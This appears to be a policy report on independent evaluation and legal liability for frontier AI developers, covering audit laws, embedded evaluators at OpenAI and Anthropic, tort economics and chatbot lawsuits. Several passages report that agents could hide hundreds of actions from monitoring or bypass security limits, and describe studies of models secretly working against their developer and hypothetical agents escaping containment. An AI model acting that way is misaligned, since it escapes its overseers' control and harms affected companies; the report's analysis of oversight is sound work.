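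Developers can also influence what the public reads. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. A lawyer may need to check a report for trade secrets, but a communications team's job is to protect the company's image. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes a less restrictive arrangement the year before, in which evaluators could publish independently after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work.

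A pilot review in the summer of 2026 shows both what access can achieve and how much control developers keep. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to study how it monitored its own agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security limits and use all of their users' permissions.

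OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not say independently what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. The review probably made OpenAI's systems safer, but it gave customers and investors much less evidence of how safe those systems had become.

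There are good reasons for some of these restrictions. Developers worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, and publishing a security flaw before anyone has fixed it would help attackers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September 2026 include time to fix problems before publication. A fixed delay would give the company time to repair a flaw, but an unlimited right to approve the report would also let it bury the finding.

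*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes general terms for auditing AI developers. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, formerly led policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing. He and his colleagues define an audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They argue that auditors should disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a separate body would inspect the auditors. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

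Many contributors work for organisations that would sell or carry out such audits, including METR and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in expanding the field. Their independence rules are more convincing because those rules would restrict their own organisations.

The proposal grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues call level 1 the peak of current practice and recommend level 2 as the next goal for the leading developers. At level 1, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they get more access and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. For now, even an evaluator with no financial ties to a developer cannot be sure that the developer has shown it everything important.

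### Who chooses, who pays and who sees the result

Most of the new rules create a market for evaluators but let developers choose their evaluator. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two such laws on 9 September 2026, including SB 813. An earlier version of SB 813 would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met an approved private body's standards. Weil wrote in July that the bill had failed, but a revised version then passed, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as Chapter 179 of that year's laws. It lets the state designate IVOs but does not require developers to use one. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, the fact that its developer had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, as Mondaq quotes the law.

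The other law, AB 1405, regulates auditors who check compliance with California law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote it, argued that the industry could not "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. From 2029, auditors must register with the state to sell these audits in California. They may not take on an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not review their own earlier work. Nobody who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months may work on it. The state can remove auditors who break the rules from its register and refer them for prosecution or other enforcement. The ban on financial interests presumably doesn't cover the audit fee, because that would rule out all paid audits.

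Illinois goes further by requiring audits of large developers from 2028 (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). Its governor signed the law, SB 315, in July. Weil describes Connecticut's pilot and the federal FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Democrat and a Republican introduced in Congress in July. The table compares these rules with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the White House accord.

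| Rule | Who needs an evaluation | Who chooses and pays the evaluator | Who sees or uses the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody, under these two laws | The developer | The developer, and a court if someone sues |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2028) | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500m | The developer | The public, in a summary |
| Connecticut pilot | Nobody, but companies can seek certification | The developer, from up to five IVOs that the state approves | A court, where certification helps the company but does not fully protect it |
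| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | The largest frontier developers | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Federal overseers |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign the code | The developer | The EU's AI Office |
| White House accord | Nobody, but it encourages companies to find an outside evaluator | The developer | Whoever the contract allows |

Access matters as much as the right to hire an evaluator. MINT Research reports that companies that sign the EU code must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. But a developer and an evaluator can disagree about what is "adequate", and an evaluator that wants another contract may not push very hard for more.

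A good evaluation also achieves little if nobody can make the developer act on it. Under AB 1405, an audit report must list remedies for the problems it finds, but a developer that did not want to hear about them could skip a voluntary audit. An Illinois developer cannot skip the audit, and the published summary might worry its customers or investors. The European Commission has stronger powers because it can order changes or impose fines under the EU's AI Act, which the code helps companies follow. The White House accord has no penalties.

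Developers have supported several of these rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the California bills. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the compulsory audits in the FRONTIER Act, the first federal requirement of this kind it has backed. Companies might welcome audits because they want customers to trust them, or because they prefer a rule that lets them choose the auditor to a stricter one. Their reaction to a rule that took away that choice would be better evidence of their motives.

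California may soon provide such a test. Governor Newsom ordered state officials to recommend stronger rules by 16 November, the date that UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* gives for their report. His office announced the report two days later. Under the plan summarised in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would need independent testing throughout training, development and release. Licensed evaluators would give regulators unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of an evaluator that was not independent enough, and order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model if its developer would not contain it.

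CalMatters reports that the experts also asked the state to consider assigning evaluators to developers. Developers would still pay the evaluators' fees, plus a surcharge to fund CalCompute, a public cloud-computing project. The plan would resemble the Gujarat arrangement if the state assigned evaluators at random, paid them from a central fund and back-checked their work. None of this is law yet, but Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom wants legislators to pass a bill before he leaves office.

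### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company for weeks or months instead of testing a finished model from their own offices. In September, Amodei and Altman promised to bring in such evaluators and give them the same access as employees.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluators come from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic is paying for the work because of its "importance and urgency", CNBC reports, but the company says the money should eventually come from a shared fund or governments. Anthropic has also been talking to METR and other non-profits that plan to use their own money to try out parts of the idea. Accenture is so large that losing Anthropic's fees might hardly matter to it, though it may hope for other business from Anthropic.

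OpenAI announced its first four embedded evaluators on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, speaking to staff whom OpenAI selects |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run, a narrower task than METR had proposed |
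| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. This is more access than most outside evaluators have had, but thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it is still well short of what Altman promised. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of them will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. An evaluator assigned to one training run probably would not notice that a team had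 skipped a required test, though an employee could.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves both the members of the evaluation teams and the staff they meet. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Control over interviews matters because evaluators may never meet the people most worried about a model. OpenAI could reasonably exclude some people for security reasons, but an outside body could review those decisions.

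Apollo's contract has better publication terms than the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request a cut just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers will at least know where evidence is missing, which they could not learn from the pilot's public summary.

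Goodfire is the closest to its client. thezvi thinks its work looks much like a contractor's, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5bn. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work could make OpenAI's models safer even if outsiders give its published findings less weight than Apollo's.

Stan Ventures, a marketing company, reports that OpenAI pays its outside assessors or subsidises their computing, and never ties the payment to the results. That rule prevents the most direct kind of pressure, but an evaluator can still worry about its next contract, which caused the problem in the $2m example. OpenAI's new protocols also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. How well they work will be clearer when an evaluator publishes findings that OpenAI would have preferred to keep private.

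### The staff OpenAI dismissed in October

An embedded evaluator learns a lot from employees, who know which records to ask for. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute over this kind of contact between employees and evaluators. All three had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

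OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It mentioned a further breach of trust but did not describe it.

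Balesni and Korbak, however, believed that OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. In an open letter, the three researchers said they thought OpenAI's stated reasons were a pretext and the real reason was their safety advocacy. Balesni later recalled that, in the week he left, evaluators were still negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, even though Altman had already promised them access like an employee's.

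Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company must be able to punish employees who leak secrets, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a product safer. But whichever account is right, the dismissals may discourage other staff from speaking to evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his description and said it was committed to working with outside assessors.

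Clear rules about what employees may tell an evaluator would protect both the company's secrets and its staff. OpenAI's November protocols include a section on conversations with employees, but the company wrote those rules itself and can change them. California's experts recommended extending the state's legal protection for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees. Current staff would benefit more from a right to speak to licensed evaluators in confidence, since they see the problems first and have the most to lose by reporting them.

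## Does liability make developers more careful?

A developer may decide to leave a fault unfixed after an evaluator reports it, but a court can make that decision expensive. Most lawsuits over accidents fall under tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation even from a company they never dealt with. Liability can therefore cover accidents that harm third parties, which give customers and investors little reason to demand care. In the care model, liability raises s, the share of the harm that the developer bears.

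### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays for an accident only if it took less care than a reasonable company would have, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. The table uses the earlier accident, with its loss of 100, and assumes that courts require moderate care.

| Care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Firm's total cost under strict liability | Firm's total cost under negligence |
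|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8 | 14 | 6 |

Moderate care is the firm's cheapest choice under both negligence and strict liability. But under negligence, victims still bear an expected loss of 10 that isn't included in the product's price, so the firm has no reason to sell less of the product or to keep a risky one off the market. Strict liability adds the 10 to the firm's costs, which is one of the main arguments for it among economists such as Shavell.

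Strict liability depends more than negligence does on victims suing. If only half of them recover their losses, a strictly liable firm pays 7.5 with no care and 8 with moderate care, so it takes none. Under negligence, the firm also pays 7.5 with no care, but only 3 with moderate care, because meeting the standard removes all of its liability. Moderate care remains worthwhile under negligence as long as victims of a careless firm recover more than 20% of their losses.

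Negligence liability covers only precautions that a court can identify and judge. Someone suing an AI developer has to show what the developer should have done differently, and for some faults researchers do not yet know what that would be. A court is also unlikely to ask whether the developer should have spent more on safety research three years earlier. Under strict liability, the developer has to answer those questions for itself, because it pays for the harm whether or not a court would find it negligent.

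American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can put others at great risk even when people are careful. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues for treating frontier AI in much the same way. After the July 2026 breaches, Porcaro (2026) made a similar case in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, arguing that developers cannot fully remove the risk to digital infrastructure. A court may not see chatbots as uncommon, since hundreds of millions of people use them, but it might more easily accept that testing an agent's ability to break into computers is uncommon.

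Companies that sell products are subject to a separate set of rules called product liability. In the United States, this liability is strict when a unit leaves the factory different from its design. When the complaint is about the design itself or a missing warning, the victim usually has to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to proving negligence. Everyone who uses a chatbot gets much the same model, so claims against AI companies are mostly about design and warnings.

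Support for holding developers liable grew in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express article *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* lists Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the White House adviser David Sacks and Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, among those who endorsed it. However, Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. A developer that has to pay for what its customers do with a model has a reason to run the service itself.

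### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose an accident would do $20bn of harm, and a precaution costing $40m a year would cut the chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5% a year. Before counting its cost, the precaution would save society $100m a year on average. The table shows how much it would save a developer that is strictly liable but can lose only what it owns.

| Most the developer can lose | Expected liability saved per year | Does it buy the precaution? |
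|---|---|---|
| $2bn | $10m | No |
| $8bn | $40m | It breaks even |
| $20bn or more | $100m | Yes |

Tripling the damages would change nothing in the first row because, as Weil puts it, judgments above what a company's assets would fetch "deter nothing". He would require developers to carry insurance so that an insurer's money was also available to pay a judgment. But the worst AI accidents could cost more than any developer or insurer could pay.

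### Punitive damages after a near miss

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil also proposes a way to make developers pay for such disasters in advance. Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, so courts should charge developers for that risk when a near miss shows that they were running it. A near miss is an accident that did harm the developer can pay for, but the same failure could have done far more. Courts would impose the charge as punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation.

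A simple formula captures the idea:

D = e × U / q

Here D is the punitive award, U is the expected catastrophic harm per year that nobody could compensate, and q is the yearly chance of a near miss. The elasticity e is the percentage by which the catastrophic risk falls when the developer reduces the chance of a near miss by 1%. Dividing by q makes up for the rarity of near misses, so the developer pays e × U per year on average. Multiplying by e makes the amount a precaution saves the developer in expected punitive damages equal to the expected catastrophic harm it prevents.

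Suppose a developer's agent has a 2% chance each year of escaping from a test and doing $100m of damage to other companies. It escapes, and a court decides that the same weaknesses created a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $1tn disaster, so U is $100m, and that e is 0.5. The award is then 0.5 × $100m / 0.02, or $2.5bn, plus $100m in compensation.

Suppose that stronger containment would cost $20m a year, halve the chance of an escape and reduce the catastrophic risk by a quarter. It would be worth $26m a year to society, because it would prevent $1m of ordinary damage and $25m of expected catastrophic harm. A developer that owed only compensation would save just $1m by adding the containment, so it would not buy it. With the punitive award, a one-percentage-point fall in the chance of paying $2.6bn would save the developer $26m, so it would buy the containment. A company worth only $600m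 would save just $6m and would not buy it, so near-miss damages do not fully solve the problem of limited assets.

Weil considers the Hugging Face breach a good example of how small and large risks overlap. The breach involved weakened safeguards and a containment failure, as would the most serious scenarios.

A developer might find it cheaper to prevent near misses than to prevent catastrophes. In the example, it could spend $20m on blocking its agents from the systems they attacked last time. If that halved the number of escapes without making a disaster any less likely, the developer would still save $26m while society gained $1m. Weil accepts that his proposal could encourage companies "to eliminate warning shots" in this way. To prevent this, he would allow punitive damages only where the most cost-effective ways to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk, and he would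 give the elasticity, e, a lot of weight. If the cheapest fix barely reduced the larger risk, e would be close to zero, and so would the punitive award.

A court would find this hard to do because nobody has data on AI catastrophes from which to estimate U or e, and the award is very sensitive to both. The award would fall to $250m if the jury believed an expert who put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000, and rise to $25bn if the jury believed one who put it at 1 in 1,000. A defender of the proposal could answer that awarding nothing also implies an estimate of the risk, one that is almost certainly too low.

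American law would have to change as well. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's argument, identifies the need to prove negligence and the tight limits on punitive damages as obstacles in current law. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil wants them available without either. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 25 times. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, and most of the people a catastrophe threatens would be outside it.

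Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law as a way to fill gaps until regulators write proper rules. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers create risks for other people. Regulators can order a precaution before anyone is hurt, but they too would need to estimate how likely a disaster is. Under Weil's plan, the developer would make the first estimate, because it would have to guess what a court might later decide.

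### Can liability discourage testing?

A developer's own test results would often be the best evidence against it. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including internal test reports and emails about them. For example, the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 rely on the company's own admissions about the Hugging Face breach, and on warnings from whistleblowers and internal watchdogs as a sign that OpenAI should have known about dangers in its products, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

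Juries may also punish a company for having studied a risk carefully. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave mock jurors hypothetical car-accident cases. The jurors tended to punish companies more if they had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of containing a fault that would do $100m of harm. A $1m test would reveal the fault, and fixing it would cost $30m. On average, the test is worth $13m to society after subtracting the costs of the test and any fix. A developer that found the fault would fix it, because otherwise its test records would guarantee that it lost in court. If the developer never tests, victims can prove negligence only a quarter of the time.

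| Rule | Developer's expected cost without the test | Developer's expected cost with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $5m | $7m |
| Negligence with a duty to test, so that victims of an untested model win 60% of the time | $12m | $7m |
| Strict liability | $20m | $7m |
| Negligence, with test records kept out of court | $5m | $6m |

Under ordinary negligence, the developer saves $2m by not testing. A duty to test changes its choice, because the missing test becomes evidence of carelessness. Testing becomes cheaper once victims of an untested model win more than 35% of the time, so the duty can work even if many victims lose. Strict liability has the same effect without requiring anyone to define an adequate test, although punitive damages for companies that knew about a danger could restore some of the incentive not to test.

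Keeping test records out of court does little in this example. A developer that found the fault would still face only a one-in-four chance of losing a lawsuit, which would cost less on average than the $30m repair. It would therefore leave the fault alone, and the test would be pointless. Protection works better when a company has to fix the problem to qualify, or when the protection covers only reports that help others avoid the same accident.

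Aviation has a system of this second kind. Pilots and other staff can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. For American hospitals, a 2005 law keeps their analyses of their own mistakes out of most lawsuits but still lets patients use their original medical records. An AI law could similarly protect a developer's report to a shared incident database while giving victims access to the logs of what its agent did.

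A federal evidence rule stops victims from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the product was defective or the company negligent. The rule exists so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. It does not cover tests the company ran before the accident, which are the tests most likely to prevent it.

Courts can also presume a fact against a company that hides evidence. Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. But the order covers only evidence at the company's disposal. A developer that never ran a test has no results to withhold, so the presumption does more to discourage developers from hiding test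 results than from skipping tests.

Another part of the directive gives developers less reason to stay ignorant of defects. A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Showing that it did not look for the defect is not enough. Courts must also presume a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If those rules require testing, skipping it makes it easier for victims to win.

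### What a safe harbour rewards

Developers often argue that they cannot tell in advance what a court will expect of them. A safe harbour offers certainty by protecting a company from liability if it meets a published standard. Its effect depends on how good the standard is and how well liability would have worked without it.

Suppose a developer's product is expected to cause $30m of harm a year. Monitoring would cost $2m and prevent $12m of that harm. A documentation programme would cost $4m and prevent $3m. With full liability, the developer chooses monitoring and skips the documentation, and the total cost to society is $20m. If the law then shields any company that completes the documentation, the developer spends $4m on documentation and drops the monitoring. The total cost to society rises to $31m, which is more than if the developer had done nothing.

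Weil objects that the liability shield in the earlier version of SB 813 would reward developers only for doing what it takes to qualify, whereas liability rewards any cost-effective way to reduce risk. A checklist can also go out of date between one model and the next.

Suppose instead that victims recover only a tenth of their losses, because AI accidents are hard to prove. The developer's expected liability is then $3m. Monitoring costs $2m but would reduce that liability by only $1.2m, so the developer does not pay for it. If a safe harbour required monitoring, the developer would pay, because spending $2m would remove the whole $3m liability. A safe harbour with a good standard can therefore produce more care than a weak liability system alone. But if victims recovered almost nothing, a developer would have no reason to seek the safe harbour.

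Supporters can also point to the effects of legal uncertainty. In *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed that companies unsure of the standard may take too little care, because they might get away with it, or too much, because extra care lowers their chance of losing. An overly careful developer could withhold a useful medical chatbot. Small developers may value certainty most, since even a lawsuit they win could ruin them.

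Some laws and bills protect companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against some data-breach claims if their cybersecurity programmes follow a recognised framework. The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect AI developers from some claims over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. In return, developers would have to publish and update documents describing their models. That would help professionals judge the products, but a developer could publish accurate documents without doing much to make its model safer.

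The revised version of SB 813 that California's governor signed in September 2026 treats an audit only as evidence that a court may consider. The EU directive gives companies even less protection. Under it, following the rules is a defence only if the rules themselves caused the defect, so a developer that has met every requirement still has a reason to fix other dangers it knows about.

### European law in December 2026

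The revised directive applies to products that companies place on the EU market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that this includes cloud services and AI systems. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, courts can presume it once the victim shows that it is likely.

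The directive covers bystanders as well as customers. As long as a company controls the product, it remains responsible for defects caused by its software updates or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. It cannot use a contract to escape liability to victims. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop and supply it outside a commercial activity, which partly answers Kahn's concern about open-source AI.

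Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. The directive does not cover property or data used only for work. A European company in Hugging Face's position therefore could not use it to recover the cost of a break-in.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped such companies. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make it easier for people and businesses to sue over careless use of AI, with rules on disclosing evidence and a presumption about what caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability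 rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act was enough. Companies can be fined under the AI Act for breaking safety rules, but those fines do not compensate victims.

National laws still differ. Italy's own rules, in force since 30 September 2026, let people harmed by AI obtain evidence, benefit from a presumption about causation and sue the responsible company's insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. Other countries were late in turning the EU directive into national law. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December. The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the old and new rules will run side by side for about ten years, because products already on the market stay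 under the old ones. In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI as products.

### American lawsuits over chatbots

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case, suing Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The ruling did not bind other courts, and the case never reached a jury. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reported that Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four other cases. The terms were not public.

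Google was a defendant although it did not run the chatbot. IBTimes UK's *Google and AI Firm Settle Contentious Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that Google had rehired Character.AI's founders and signed a licensing deal with the start-up, reportedly worth $2.7bn. Google has said that it had no role in designing or managing the start-up's model. Suing a wealthy partner is one way to seek compensation that a start-up may be unable to pay. The risk of such lawsuits gives large companies a reason to check the safety records of the firms they make deals with.

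| Cases | Main complaint | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia and four others against Character.AI and Google | Chatbots harmed teenagers | Settlement agreed in January 2026 |
| Users and families against OpenAI, in California state courts | Injuries, deaths and psychological harm linked to ChatGPT | Many cases now run together in one proceeding, and lawyers filed four more in October 2026 |
| Survivors and victims' families against OpenAI, in a federal court in Florida | ChatGPT's part in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University | OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended claims in November 2026 |
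| Florida and eight other states against OpenAI | Florida raised concerns similar to those of the other eight, which accuse OpenAI of false safety claims and misuse of children's data | Florida sued in June 2026 and the others in October |
| A non-profit against OpenAI, in California | Unfair competition through the Hugging Face breach | Filed in September 2026 |

OpenAI's defence in the Florida shooting cases tests the limits of all three liability rules. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, which would defeat a negligence claim. In October, it added that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The victims then amended their claims, and on 25 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those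 too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If courts accept both arguments, it could be hard to sue a developer when someone uses its chatbot to commit a crime. The recent private suits in California plead both negligence and product liability, so they could continue if one of those claims fails (IT-Online, 2026, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*).

Florida has also asked a state court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by an outside group. Such an order would apply before an accident and would work regardless of the company's assets, but a judge would have to decide whether the measures were good enough.

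In *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, Kovacs (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for what autonomous AI does is an open legal question. A California law (AB 316) has partly answered that question. Since January 2026, companies that develop, modify or use AI cannot defend themselves by arguing that the system acted autonomously, but victims still have to prove the rest of their case.

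### Pending bills

Two federal bills that respond to the breaches of 2026 would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the developers and operators, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). They are the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and the CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would go further by classifying AI systems as products and creating a federal right to sue over defects.

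Other bills focus more on what developers find out and report. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report incidents, and a separate bill by Representative Deborah Ross would help people report flaws in AI systems voluntarily. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to widen incident reporting, and that her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump can still veto what they pass.

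A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the AI system, which is close to what Weil recommends for third-party accidents. The bill did not pass that year. California adopted a narrower rule for companion chatbots, and since January 2026 users have been able to sue companies that break its safety requirements.

### What happened in other industries

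*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), by Viscusi and Michael Moore, is the best-known test of companies' frequent warning that liability will stop them from innovating. It compared liability costs with research spending among American manufacturers. Low and moderate liability costs were associated with more product research, probably because companies were redesigning products to be safer, but very high costs were associated with less. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%.

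In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that inventors filed fewer patents for medical devices when American states limited how much patients could win in lawsuits against doctors and hospitals. Doctors who fear lawsuits will pay for equipment that makes mistakes less likely, so limiting their liability reduced demand for safer equipment. A hospital or bank that is liable for its AI system's mistakes might likewise look for a more reliable model.

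Their later paper, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), shows that liability can also discourage innovation. In the late 1980s, jaw implants made by a small company called Vitek began to fail. Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Patents for implants fell sharply compared with those for other medical devices, while patenting of the materials did not change significantly. In 1998 Congress gave the suppliers protection from such suits.

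AI developers also supply many small companies that build specialised products. A developer that earned little from a medical start-up but could be liable for harm to any of its patients might stop selling to it. The comparison with DuPont is limited because DuPont had no part in designing the implants, while an AI developer decides much of how its model behaves.

The evidence on whether liability improves safety is mixed. In a study of American states from 1970 to 1998, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) found that no-fault laws, which restrict injured people's right to sue other drivers, increased traffic deaths by about 6%. But Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd (2007) found that several other limits on lawsuits were associated with fewer non-traffic accidental deaths, perhaps because lower liability costs made medicines and safety equipment cheaper. In their case against product liability,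 Polinsky and Shavell pointed out that studies of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine had found no clear improvement in safety.

Evidence from small aircraft suggests one reason for the disagreement. A 1994 law freed manufacturers from most liability for planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) found that accidents became less likely once a plane passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots who could no longer expect compensation took more care. Liability can therefore make potential victims less careful. Third parties harmed by an AI accident usually have much less control over the danger than a pilot has over a plane, so this effect should be smaller for them. None of these studies covers kinds of disaster that have never happened, and for those the main doubt is whether companies would respond to the threat of a lawsuit at all.

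### What AI companies changed after lawsuits

Character.AI announced new safety features around the time Garcia filed her suit, and ended open-ended conversations for under-18s a year later. OpenAI announced its parental controls about a week after Adam Raine's parents sued it in August 2025. The short gap suggests that the lawsuit at least affected the timing, although OpenAI could hardly have designed the controls from scratch in a week.

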